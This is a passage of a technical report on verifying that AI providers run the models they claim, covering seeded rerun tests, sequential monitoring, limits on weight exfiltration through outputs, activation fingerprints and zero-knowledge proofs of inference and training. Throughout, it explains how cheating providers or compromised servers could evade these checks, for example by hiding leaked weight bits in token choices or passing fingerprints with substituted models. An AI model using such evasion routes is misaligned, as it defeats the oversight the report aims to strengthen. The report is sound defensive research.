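The verifier can rerun an answer faster than the provider generated it, because it already has the whole text and can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another. Rinberg and colleagues say this is typically 3 to 10 times as fast. At that speed, rerunning 1% of answers would add well under 1% to the computing bill. The verifier predicts each token from the text that the provider actually returned, so a single mismatch doesn't affect the checks on later tokens. If it wrote its own answer and chose "the cat sat beside" where the provider had "the cat sat on", everything after that would differ.

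### Why honest reruns disagree

Inference has the same rounding problem as training, because the order in which a chip adds numbers affects the last digits of the result. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the model Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when run 1,000 times on the same prompt with sampling randomness turned off.

The order of additions depends partly on how busy the server is. Servers process requests from many users together in a batch, and chips use different kernels (the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication) for different batch sizes. Kernels also differ between types of chip and versions of the software. Mixture-of-experts models add another source of noise because they send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, and a tiny numerical change can send a token to a different expert. When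 experts have limited capacity, a token's route may also depend on what other users ask at the same time.

A provider can remove much of this noise by using kernels that give the same result for any batch size. A verifier with the same chips and software could then check whether the tokens match. But many providers use their own mix of chips and software, so Karvonen and colleagues expect verifiers will still need statistical tests.

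Knowing the seed makes the statistical test far more powerful, because it usually leaves only one acceptable token. Suppose that after "the cat sat", the verifier calculates totals of 5.30 for "on", 5.29 for "beside" and 3.10 for "under", so the provider should have returned "on". If it returned "beside", the shortfall is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it returned "under", the shortfall is 2.20, which rounding is unlikely to explain. Without the seed, all three words would look like reasonable choices. DiFR uses this shortfall as its score, capped so that a few extreme values don't dominate, and averages it over many tokens.

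Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured how often honest reruns produce different tokens. The mismatch rate was 0.40% of tokens for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.55% for Qwen3-32B, but around 1.7% for two mixture-of-experts models. Between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, so an alarm triggered by any mismatch would be useless. Nearly all the mismatches occurred where the model's two leading tokens were close in score. The mismatch rate was 10–40% where they were almost tied, compared with less than 0.1% where the gap was widest. Expert routing may explain why the mixture-of-experts models had more mismatches, but four models are too few to establish this.

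### How much text a check needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested DiFR on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They generated answers to 2,000 prompts, first with the declared settings on different chips to measure the noise in honest runs, and then with one setting deliberately wrong. The results below are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest of the three. Each figure is the probability that a batch of tokens from the wrong set-up scores worse than an honest batch, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

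| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.702 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The cache stores the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens, and keeping it at lower precision saves memory. A few hundred tokens, about the length of one answer, are enough to detect 4-bit weights, while detecting an 8-bit cache takes thousands. The verifier could not distinguish the small change in temperature from noise because the honest baseline combined different chips. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect that change too.

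A verifier without the seed can only measure the average probability the model assigns to the text. Karvonen and colleagues showed that a provider can defeat this test by adjusting the temperature of a quantised model until the average matches the expected value. Detection then fell almost to chance, while the test that uses the seed remained accurate.

### False alarms and missed substitutions

A simplified version of the test shows how the verifier has to trade one kind of error against another. For Llama 3.1 8B, Karvonen and colleagues found that about 99% of tokens matched when the provider was honest and 92% when it used 4-bit weights. Suppose the verifier ignores the size of each shortfall, just counts mismatches, and treats tokens as independent. In 100 tokens it should expect about one mismatch from an honest provider and eight from a cheat. The binomial distribution gives the error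 rates for different alarm thresholds:

| Tokens checked | Mismatches that trigger an alarm | Honest provider accused | 4-bit model missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 or more | 7.9% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 4 or more | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 5 or more | 0.3% | 9.0% |
| 300 | 10 or more | 0.1% | 0.03% |

With 100 tokens, a stricter threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. Checking 300 tokens reduces both.

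A provider could respond by using the 4-bit model for only one answer in ten. The verifier would then need to check 44 answers to have a 99% chance of including a quantised one, according to the formula for random spot checks. But if it applied the 300-token test to each of 44 honest answers, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 4%. After 1,000 honest answers, it would be 64%. A regulator that watches a provider for years would almost certainly accuse it falsely at some point, unless the regulator adjusts the test for the number of answers checked.

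### Monitoring that never stops

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues designed a test that remains valid however long monitoring continues. The verifier starts with an evidence score of 1. After each answer it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch above a certain size and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the verifier reacts. It must choose λ before seeing the answer.

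For example, let q be 10% and λ be 5. An answer with a large mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. If the provider is honest, the average factor is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that an honest provider's score ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, even if monitoring never ends. If large mismatches occur in 40% of answers, the score typically passes 200 after about 20 answers.

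The full method computes seven such scores, each for a different size of mismatch, and averages them. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, even allowing for errors in estimating q. This guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and serving software resemble those the verifier used to estimate q. If the provider upgraded its chips or attracted a new kind of customer, the verifier would have to estimate q again and make sure the provider was honest during that calibration.

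### Bounding what the outputs can carry

Rinberg et al. and Ortega-Fernandez et al. both wanted to detect a compromised server that leaks the model's weights through its answers. This is harder than detecting a cheaper model, because the adversary adapts to the verifier. Rinberg et al. define security through a game in which the adversary controls the server and receives a random string of n bits. To win, it must return an answer that the verifier accepts and that lets an outside accomplice reconstruct the string. A verification rule is secure with parameters α and ε if it flags honest answers with probability at most α and no adversary wins with probability greater than 2⁻ⁿ + ε, where 2⁻ⁿ is the probability of guessing the string blindly.

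The verifier can calculate an upper limit on the leak without knowing the adversary's method. If it would accept any of |Aₜ| tokens at position t, then the answer can carry at most

Σ log₂ |Aₜ| bits

A token position can carry one bit of information if two tokens are acceptable there, and none if only one is. If 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, a 500-token answer can carry at most 10 bits. Without any check, the same answer could carry about 8,500 bits with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

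To decide which tokens are acceptable, Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely the noise in an honest run is to produce each one, using a different estimator for each of the two common sampling methods. For Gumbel-max, the estimator adds simulated noise to the totals and calculates the probability that the logged token's total would exceed the prescribed token's. The other method lays the tokens' probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and uses the seed to pick a point on it. Its estimator replaces that point with a bell curve centered on it and measures how much of the curve falls on the logged token's stretch of the line.

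In experiments with four open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, the limit on leakage for Qwen3-30B-A3B was less than 0.5% of the information in the traffic. At that limit, leaking a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The false-positive rate is less clear, since it is given as below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the introduction. Rinberg and colleagues also left open how to combine suspicious tokens over time. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used the rule as an immediate alarm, it raised false alarms in at least 98% of honest streams of 250 answers. Their own test had no false alarms in the same simulations and detected an adversary without the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers. Against an adversary with the seed, it missed some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token, which is too slow to steal a large model quickly but fast enough to steal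 a password.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

Comparing tokens is a weak check, because a cheaper model often picks the same token as the model the provider claims to run. The two models' internal values differ even when their tokens match, so the provider can supply a short fingerprint of those values for the verifier to compare with its own rerun. The fingerprint can't be a cryptographic hash, because the values vary slightly between honest reruns and any difference would change the hash.

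In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) found that large values inside the model are less sensitive to rounding than small ones. For every 32 tokens, their method records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer and packs them into 258 bytes. The verifier compares the values' exponents, which give their rough size, and accepts up to 38 mismatches. Honest reruns on different chips and software never produced more than 28 mismatches, while switching to another model produced at least 125 and secretly adding a short instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67. The method made no errors in these tests, but it can't reliably detect 8-bit precision across different set-ups, and Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning to be hard to detect.

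Karvonen and colleagues instead compress the internal values with a random projection, which approximately preserves the distance between two sets of values. Their method detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC.

Fingerprints have a weakness that the seeded test avoids. A provider could generate an answer with a smaller model, then run the finished text through the large model once to get a correct fingerprint, even though the large model did not write the text. A careful verifier would therefore check both the fingerprints and the seeded tokens.

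TOPLOC has already worked outside the laboratory. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on computers contributed by people the organisers had no reason to trust. These computers generated the model's attempts at tasks, and validators checked the fingerprints up to 100 times faster than the computers had generated the text. The system rewarded contributors for valid work and penalised them for invalid work, and they did not know which batches the validators would check. Checking fingerprints this way partly fills a gap left by the tests of training transcripts, which cannot handle data that the model produces during training.

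### Checking without a full rerun

Two newer approaches spare the verifier from rerunning the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the first. The provider puts every intermediate value of the computation into a Merkle tree, then opens a few entries along random paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full cryptographic proof.

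Checking a few entries can be enough because models that behave differently also tend to have different intermediate values, so substituting a model should make a large fraction of the entries false. Anchuri and colleagues found this pattern in an image classifier and in Llama-2-7B, and all the forgeries they tried failed. But the pattern is an observation about particular models, and it probably gives less protection against a lightly modified copy. The method is better suited to repeated audits of a provider that fears penalties than to a single high-stakes check.

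The other approach builds on private inference, in which a provider runs a model on a prompt it cannot read. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the user hides three extra tokens at random positions in the prompt. A trusted party has calculated the correct logits for these tokens in advance. The provider can't tell which tokens are the test, so it risks being caught unless it runs the right model on all of them. In experiments, noise changed the logits by at most 10.9 in total when the provider ran the right model, while a single step of fine-tuning changed them by at least 471.

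A provider might still skip a few tokens and hope that none of them was a test. A second version of the protocol therefore adds a secret signal to every token of the prompt, and the user tries to recover the signal from the results. Recovery succeeds for about 99% of tokens. If errors were independent, a user who required all 128 tokens in a sequence to match would reject an honest provider 72% of the time, so the check would have to tolerate some errors.

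This version took 22 seconds to produce one token with Llama-2-7B, compared with 370 seconds for a system based on zero-knowledge proofs. Almost all of the 22 seconds is spent on privacy, so verification adds little time only for users who would use private inference anyway. The protocol splits the work between two servers, and its guarantees fail if they collude.

### Who has to hold the weights

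Rerunning a model requires its weights, the provider's sampling code and enough chips. Outsiders can already do this for open models. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B, with the temperature set to zero so that they didn't need a seed. Groq and SiliconFlow gave results consistent with the precision they advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. A failed check therefore shows that the provider's set-up differs from the verifier's, which may have an innocent explanation. A dishonest provider could also pass the check by using the full model only for requests at temperature zero.

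For a closed model, the developer may be the only party able to do the rerun. Rerunning a sample would still protect the developer from hackers, disloyal employees and faulty software, but it wouldn't protect outsiders from the developer, which would control both the servers and the verifier. The developer could also leave answers out of the log unless someone independently recorded the data centre's traffic.

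A regulator could ask for a copy of the weights, but it would then have to guard them as well as the developer does. It would be safer to use a cluster that both sides trust, like the one Shavit suggested for training records. The regulator would check that the hash of the weights matches that of the version evaluators tested, and would pick answers from the log for the cluster to rerun. Two rival states would find it much harder to agree on such a cluster, since each would be placing its most valuable models in a building that the other helps control.

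## Zero-knowledge proofs that a given model produced an output

Checking a model's answer by rerunning the model requires its weights, but a zero-knowledge proof can show that the weights a provider committed to produced the answer, without revealing them. Anyone can check such a proof without trusting the provider's hardware, but producing it is slow. In the fastest systems of late 2026, proving an answer takes roughly 40 to 95 times as long as computing it, and a leading system from 2024 took more than 2,000 times as long.

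### Turning a model into whole numbers

Proof systems work with equations over a finite field. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, with arithmetic that wraps around at p like the hours on a clock. A model's weights are fractions, so the prover has to convert them to whole numbers. In a fixed-point format with ten fractional bits, 0.75 becomes 768, which is 0.75 × 1,024. Multiplying two such numbers gives a result with twenty fractional bits, so the prover has to round it back to ten and prove that it rounded correctly.

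A dishonest prover can exploit wrapping around. If p is 101, then 7 × 15 = 105 becomes 4, and a prover could pass off 4 as the product. The designer therefore has to show that no value in the computation can reach p. Many systems use primes of about 256 bits, which leave plenty of room but make every multiplication slow. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a faster prover that uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, which fits in a 32-bit word. The sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers is at most about 529 million, safely below p. Every other step of the model needs a similar bound.

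### Sumcheck, round by round

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check such a sum without adding up the terms itself.

Suppose the prover claims that the products of the matching entries of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 1, 3, 5) add up to 33. Two bits label the four positions as 00, 01, 10 and 11. The protocol lets each bit take values other than 0 and 1 by drawing a straight line through each pair of entries whose labels differ only in that bit. Let X be the first bit. In the first list, the entries at 00 and 10 are 1 and 3, which gives the line 1 + 2X, and the entries at 01 and 11 are 2 and 4, which gives 2 + 2X. The lines for the second list are 2 + X and 1 + 4X.

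**Round 1.** The prover multiplies the matching lines, adds the results and sends the verifier

g(X) = (1 + 2X)(2 + X) + (2 + 2X)(1 + 4X) = 4 + 15X + 10X²

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 4 + 29 = 33, as claimed. It then picks a random number, say 3, and computes g(3) = 139. Setting X = 3 in the lines shortens the lists to (7, 8) and (5, 13), and the prover now has to show that the products of their matching entries add up to 139.

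**Round 2.** The prover does the same with the shorter lists and sends

h(Y) = (7 + Y)(5 + 8Y) = 35 + 61Y + 8Y²

The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 35 + 104 = 139, picks another random number, say 2, and computes h(2) = 189.

In the final check, setting Y = 2 reduces each list to a single number, 9 and 21. Their product is 189, so the verifier accepts.

If the prover claims 34, it has to send a polynomial that fits the false total, such as 5 + 14X + 10X², which passes the first check because 5 + 29 = 34. But at X = 3 this polynomial gives 137, while the products of the shortened lists add up to 139. This leaves the prover with another false claim, which it can't carry past the final check because no rounds remain. The prover escapes detection only if the verifier happens to pick a number where the false and true polynomials agree. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points,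 so the chance of this is at most 2/p per round.

A sum of a million terms needs only 20 rounds, because each round halves the lists. With a 31-bit prime, a cheating prover has about a one-in-a-billion chance of success per round. That is too high, because a Sable proof involves around half a million random choices and the prover could retry many times in private. Solberg therefore draws the random numbers from a larger field with about 2¹²⁴ elements. To avoid a live conversation with the verifier, the prover gets each "random" number by hashing everything it has sent so far, so it cannot choose a convenient one.

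The method extends from one sum to a whole matrix product. The verifier chooses random multipliers that blend all the rows of the first matrix into one row and all the columns of the second into one column. One sumcheck then tests the blended result, which is almost certainly wrong if any entry of the claimed product is wrong. In one layer of Qwen2.5-32B, the model Solberg used, multiplying the activations for 4,096 tokens by one of the large weight matrices takes about 5.8 × 10¹¹ multiplications. The prover's extra work grows with the total number of entries in the two matrices and their product, which is only about 2.8 × 10⁸. Proving matrix multiplication, the part of running a model that takes the most computation, therefore adds relatively little work.

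The final check still requires two numbers, 9 and 21 in the example, that depend on every entry of the original lists. One list usually comes from the layer below, so the prover runs another sumcheck to justify its number. The prover repeats this back through the model until it reaches the prompt, which the verifier knows. The other list holds weights, which the verifier must not see, so its number has to come from the commitment.

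### Lookup tables for everything else

Sums of products can't express the rest of the model well. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, uses exponentials, and other steps involve square roots or division with rounding. For these steps, the prover lists every valid input-output pair in a table and commits to the table in advance. The prover then uses a lookup argument to prove that each pair used in the computation appears in the table.

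A common version, LogUp, compares two sums of fractions. Suppose the table contains 2, 3 and 5, and the computation used 2, 2 and 5. The prover commits to the values it used and to how often it used each table entry: twice, never and once. The verifier then picks a random number, say 10, and the two sides should match:

1/(10 − 2) + 1/(10 − 2) + 1/(10 − 5) = 2/(10 − 2) + 0/(10 − 3) + 1/(10 − 5) = 0.45

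If the prover had used 4 instead of 5, the left side would be about 0.417. The prover had to fix its counts before it knew the random number, so the right side could match only by luck. To look up a pair instead of a single value, the system first combines the pair's input and output into one number using another random multiplier.

LogUp can miss cheating in small fields. If a prover looks up the same false value exactly p times, where p is the field's prime, the p identical fractions add up to zero. This matters for language models because proving a 16,384-token sequence with Qwen2.5-32B requires about 720 billion lookups, more than 300 times Sable's prime. Solberg splits the lookups into 726 groups, each too small for a false value to cancel out.

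### Committing to the weights once

A plain Merkle tree can open individual weights, but sumcheck requires a single number that combines all of them. The prover therefore encodes the list of weights with an error-correcting code before building the tree. In Sable, the code doubles the length of the list, and changing even one weight changes more than half of the encoded values, so a modest number of random openings is enough to confirm the combined number. Other systems use elliptic curves instead of hashes for the commitment. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia and colleagues compared the two approaches on one transformer block (a layer of a language model). With hashes, the proof was about seven times as large, but the prover took a third less time and the verifier about 60% less.

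The weights don't change between requests, so the provider commits to them once. In FlashProve, the prototype from Anthropic and its academic partners, the commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec. The number is limited because each proof opens a little of the committed data, which eventually uses up the random padding that hides the weights.

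Sable has no such padding, and each proof reveals a few hundred values from every block of stretched weights. Solberg calculated that after about 19,000 proofs, a client could recover all of a closed model's weights by solving linear equations. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public. A short, convincing proof of inference is not necessarily zero-knowledge, and a developer that assumes it is could accidentally reveal its model's weights.

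A commitment can help oversight by tying the served model to the one evaluators tested, if the proofs for the test answers and the proofs users receive refer to the same commitment. But a commitment does not show that the weights are good. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which a provider keeps the advertised architecture and number of parameters but chooses weights that make most of the computation trivial, and the proofs still pass verification.

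### Why proving is slow

If matrix products take little computation to prove, the overhead must have other causes. AI chips get their speed from special units that multiply numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The field arithmetic in proofs runs mostly on the chips' general integer units, where a single 256-bit multiplication takes many smaller ones. Developers of provers started using the special units only recently.

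The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, including each attention score, rounding and lookup. When a model runs normally, the chip discards most of these immediately. Solberg's proof of a 16,384-token sequence commits to about 6 × 10¹¹ numbers besides the weights, about 18 times the number of weights. At four bytes each, they would fill 2.4 terabytes, but the graphics card has only 96 gigabytes of memory. Sable therefore works on one layer at a time and recomputes values that it doesn't have room to store.

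Committing to so much data is slow. Xia and colleagues cite a case in which committing to about 270 million numbers and proving one evaluation of them took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor. The data must also fit in memory. When they ran DeepProve, a system for small models, on a model with just 270 million parameters, it failed on a 40-gigabyte GPU but worked on an 80-gigabyte one. It also needed 60 gigabytes of ordinary memory for 64 tokens and 260 gigabytes for 1,024.

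To find out which of these costs matters most, Xia and colleagues timed the stages of several provers. The answer was different for each one:

| Prover and test | Largest cost | Share of proving time |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, one layer of a 7B model, 1,024 tokens | Opening commitments | 36% |
| zkLLM, one layer of a 7B model, 2,048 tokens | Computing the intermediate values | 44% |
| Expander, one transformer block | Sumchecks | 80–85% |
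| ZKTorch, part of a transformer block | Making commitments | 56% |

Doubling the length of the text changed which part of zkLLM's proving took the most time. Opening commitments to the weights takes about the same time for any text, but the number of intermediate values grows linearly with the text's length, and quadratically for attention.

A faster chip or program for one stage may therefore speed up the whole proof much less than it speeds up that stage. Xia and colleagues mention a GPU program that made sumcheck eight times as fast but whole proofs only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. They also made four successive changes meant to speed up zkLLM's code, but some slowed it down, and together they reduced the proving time only from 29.1 seconds to 29.0. Of the 20 hardware designs they reviewed, only three had been tested on neural networks, all of them image models. This suggests that large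 gains are still available, but they will probably come from designing the number format, the proof system and the hardware together.

### How fast the provers are

The early systems handled small models or only parts of the computation. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) proved a pass through GPT-2 on an ordinary processor. *zkLLM* reached 13 billion parameters in 2024 by combining sumcheck with lookups and a special protocol for attention. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved whole generated answers instead of single passes. One pass over the finished text covers every token, so the system doesn't have to prove the growing text again for each new one.

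Proving speeds rose sharply in the second half of 2026. In August the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding and a prover that handles a model with 31 billion parameters at 53 tokens per second. FlashProve and Sable followed in November.

| System | Model | Reported result | Tokens per second | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 21.8 s for a pass of about 32 tokens | 1.5 | CPU server |
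| zkLLM | 13B | 803 s for a pass of 2,048 tokens | 2.6 | One A100 |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 (124M) | 174 tokens per minute | 2.9 | CPU server |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 (270M) | 86 tokens per minute | 1.4 | CPU server |
| Attestable (alpha) | Gemma 4 (31B) | 53 tokens per second, one 16K sequence | 53 | One H100 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400B, 17B active per token) | About 110 tokens per second, 1,024-token requests | 110 | One H100 |
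| Sable | Qwen2.5 (32B) | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 44 | One RTX PRO 6000 |

The rows are not directly comparable because the systems differ in hardware, number formats, security levels and text lengths, and don't all prove the same thing. Sable achieves its speed without zero knowledge, and FlashProve's default proof checks only one token, as explained below. Still, the progress is too large for these differences alone to explain. Solberg calculated that Sable needs 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM, although part of that speedup comes from a newer GPU.

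Attestable's result is the hardest to assess. The company calls its figures alpha results and states two limits: the system supports up to 16,000 tokens, and it converts all matrix products to 8-bit integers. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that the model accepts sixteen times as many tokens. As of 12 August, Attestable had not named its proof system, published a security analysis or released anything that would let others repeat the benchmark. The speed is plausible, since two systems with public code have reached the same range. But a regulator couldn't rely on the proofs, because nobody outside the company can examine their security.

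Some designs try to make proving faster by proving less or by splitting up the work. *NANOZK* describes proving each layer separately, so that many machines can work in parallel, and choosing the most influential layers when proving all of them is impractical. A provider that knew the choice in advance could cheat in the other layers, and noze quotes a warning from the paper that full soundness requires checking every layer. DeepProve can also spread a proof over several machines, and Gailly and colleagues reached 1,855 tokens per minute that way. In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) break the model into standard operations and build a reusable proof method for each, which should make new architectures easier to support.

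Proofs also have to be practical for the recipient. A FlashProve proof is nearly 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. An auditor could manage either, but few users would want a download that large with every answer. One solution is recursion, in which the prover makes a second, much smaller proof that the first one passes its check. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) uses recursion to keep proofs the same size for any model. Solberg estimates that a first layer of recursion would add about 10% to Sable's proving time, but has built only some of the layer's components.

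Long texts are still difficult to prove. Sable took 1.57 times as long to prove one sequence of 16,384 tokens as four sequences of 4,096, because attention compares every token with all the earlier ones. It ran out of memory at 32,000 tokens. AI agents that work for hours on a large codebase can process far longer texts.

### What the proof covers

A valid proof can still leave a provider room to cheat if the statement it proves is too narrow. By default, a FlashProve proof shows that one token is the model's highest-scoring continuation of the text before it. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser criterion. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the provider cut short would pass as complete. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a follow-up aimed at commercial services, includes proofs of full replies.

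Solberg's statement includes all the generated tokens, the rule for when to stop, and the sampling. As in the recomputation checks, the provider can't choose the seed freely, because the seed depends on a random number from the client. The provider could still refuse to answer until a client's number suits it, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

The user also needs to know the full text that the model received, because providers usually add their own instructions before the user's prompt. If a provider kept those instructions secret, it could prove only that the model gave this answer to some longer text that included the prompt, and the user couldn't tell whether the provider had told the model to mislead them.

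### What it would cost to prove a sample

A provider can prove only a sample of its answers. At about two operations per parameter per token, running a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens without a proof takes 2 × 13 × 10⁹ × 2,048 ≈ 5.3 × 10¹³ operations, or about 0.35 seconds at 150 trillion operations per second. zkLLM's 803-second proof takes roughly 2,000 times as long. If the provider proved one request in 100,000, its computing bill would rise by about 2%.

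Xia and colleagues measured a slowdown for zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model that looks much smaller, at 249 to 341 times, but it covers the proof of only one layer. Their figures for 2,048 tokens imply a running time without proof of 0.19 seconds, about what the whole model should take at the speed assumed above. If they compared the proof of one layer with a run of the whole model, proving all 32 layers would take around 8,000 times as long as running the model. They also found that, in the version of the code they measured, a proof still verified after the weights were changed, so zkLLM is better treated as a research result than as a tool.

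A service that handles ten million requests a day and proves one in 100,000 would produce 100 proofs a day. If it secretly used a cheaper model for 3% of its answers, 100 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those answers. With an overhead of 50 times, close to Sable's, the same 2% budget would cover 4,000 proofs a day, enough to detect a substitution in fewer than one answer in a thousand. One Sable proof of a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents at public GPU rental prices.

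As with other spot checks, the provider has to commit to all its answers before the verifier picks the sample, and a missing proof has to count as a failure. The provider can produce the proof hours or days later if it has kept the prompt and the seed. If someone needs certainty about one answer, such as a model's advice in a military crisis, the provider would have to prove that specific answer, which would take minutes with current systems.

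### The proved model and the served model

Providers normally serve models in floating-point arithmetic, which causes small mismatches that recomputation can tolerate but a proof of exact equations can't. Nearly all the systems above therefore prove a slightly different, integer version of the model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that such proofs are about a stand-in for the computation that took place.

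The size of the difference depends on the conversion. Solberg compared Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the usual 16-bit version on Wikipedia text, and both ranked the same token first at 86.3% of positions. For FlashProve, the two versions disagreed at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If mismatches were independent, a rate of 13.7% would leave about a 5% chance of 20 tokens in a row matching. A provider therefore can't serve the ordinary model and afterwards prove that the integer version wrote the same text.

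It could serve the integer version to everyone instead. Solberg built a server that does this, and it took 1.86 seconds for a job that a standard server using 8-bit floating-point numbers finished in a little over one second. Compared with the standard server, Sable's overhead is about 90 times instead of 50. Quality appears to drop only slightly on ordinary tasks. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

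Better conversion can reduce the gap further. Solberg traced about a third of the loss in Qwen2.5 to storing part of the attention calculation in 8 bits. On the Qwen3 models, scaling those numbers differently removed 23% of the loss in one case and 53% in the other, without adding to the computation needed for the proof. Xia and colleagues report that 12-bit integers closely preserve the output of small language models. Attestable proves the nonlinear steps in floating point and uses integers only for the matrix products. FlashProve's looser setting for stored replies tolerates some differences, but any tolerance gives a dishonest provider some freedom to choose the words of the reply.

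The most thorough solution would be to design models for integer arithmetic from the start. Xia and colleagues list this first among their open problems because it would also make proving faster. The chips would already produce the intermediate values needed for the proof during ordinary use. It isn't yet clear whether models trained this way would be as accurate, or whether different chips would give identical results.

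Until then, evaluators should test the integer version if that is what the provider will serve and prove. Solberg's benchmarks measure knowledge, arithmetic and text prediction, not whether a converted model still refuses dangerous requests as reliably as the original. A proof about the converted weights doesn't show that the results of safety tests on the original weights still apply.

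## Zero-knowledge proofs about how a model was trained

A proof of inference shows which weights produced an answer, but not how the developer obtained those weights. Zero-knowledge proofs can also cover training, and a developer might use them to support three different claims. The first is that it executed every training step as declared, so the stated starting weights, data and settings produced this model. The second is that the run had a certain property, such as staying under a compute limit, leaving out certain data, or adding noise to protect the people in the data. The third is only that the finished model reaches a stated score.

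Each claim can be true while the others are false. A developer could run every training step as declared on data it had no right to use, and a stolen model could score very well. The claims also differ greatly in how much computation they take to prove, because a developer can prove a score without going back over the training run.

### Proving every step

Each training step runs the model forwards to measure its errors, then backwards to work out the gradient. If a layer multiplies its input X by the weights W to give Y, the backward pass takes the gradient for Y and computes two more products:

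∇X = ∇Y·Wᵀ  and  ∇W = Xᵀ·∇Y

Here ᵀ means that the matrix's rows and columns are swapped. As in a proof of inference, the prover can use sumcheck for these products and lookup tables for most other operations, but it must prove three matrix products instead of one, as well as the update to each weight. Because the weights change at every step, the prover also can't commit to them once and reuse the commitment, as an inference provider can.

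Garg and colleagues published the first practical proofs of training in 2023, for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues published Kaizen, a system that could prove training steps for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Kaizen took 882 seconds per step. At that speed, it would take more than two years to prove a run of 78,000 steps, as long as the one in the first proof-of-learning experiments.

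For some kinds of model, the prover can avoid going through the training steps. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) does this for XGBoost, a popular method that builds a series of decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The proof checks the finished trees against the committed data to confirm that each branch splits the data in the best available way and that each leaf has the right value. The paper shows that a model passes this check if and only if training on that data would have produced it. Nobody has found a similar shortcut for neural networks, because their final weights depend on the whole path that training took.

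For large language models, researchers have started with fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a little more training. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps the original weights fixed. It trains only pairs of narrow matrices and adds the product of each pair to one of some of the model's large weight matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while a pair of matrices of width 8 has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The prover can therefore commit to nearly all the weights just once.

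In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented the first system for proving LoRA fine-tuning steps. They later renamed the system VeriLoRA. On one A100 GPU, proving a step took from 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters to 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as running it.

Making the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, bringing the total for the slowest model to 803 seconds. Each step used a single training example, whereas developers normally use many. If the time grew in proportion, a modest run of 1,000 steps with 32 examples each could occupy the GPU for up to 300 days.

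Checking a VeriLoRA proof takes two to four seconds, which is much less time than generating the proof but probably more than ten times as long as running the training step itself. A verifier with access to the data and weights would do better to repeat the training, so the proof is useful only because it keeps them secret.

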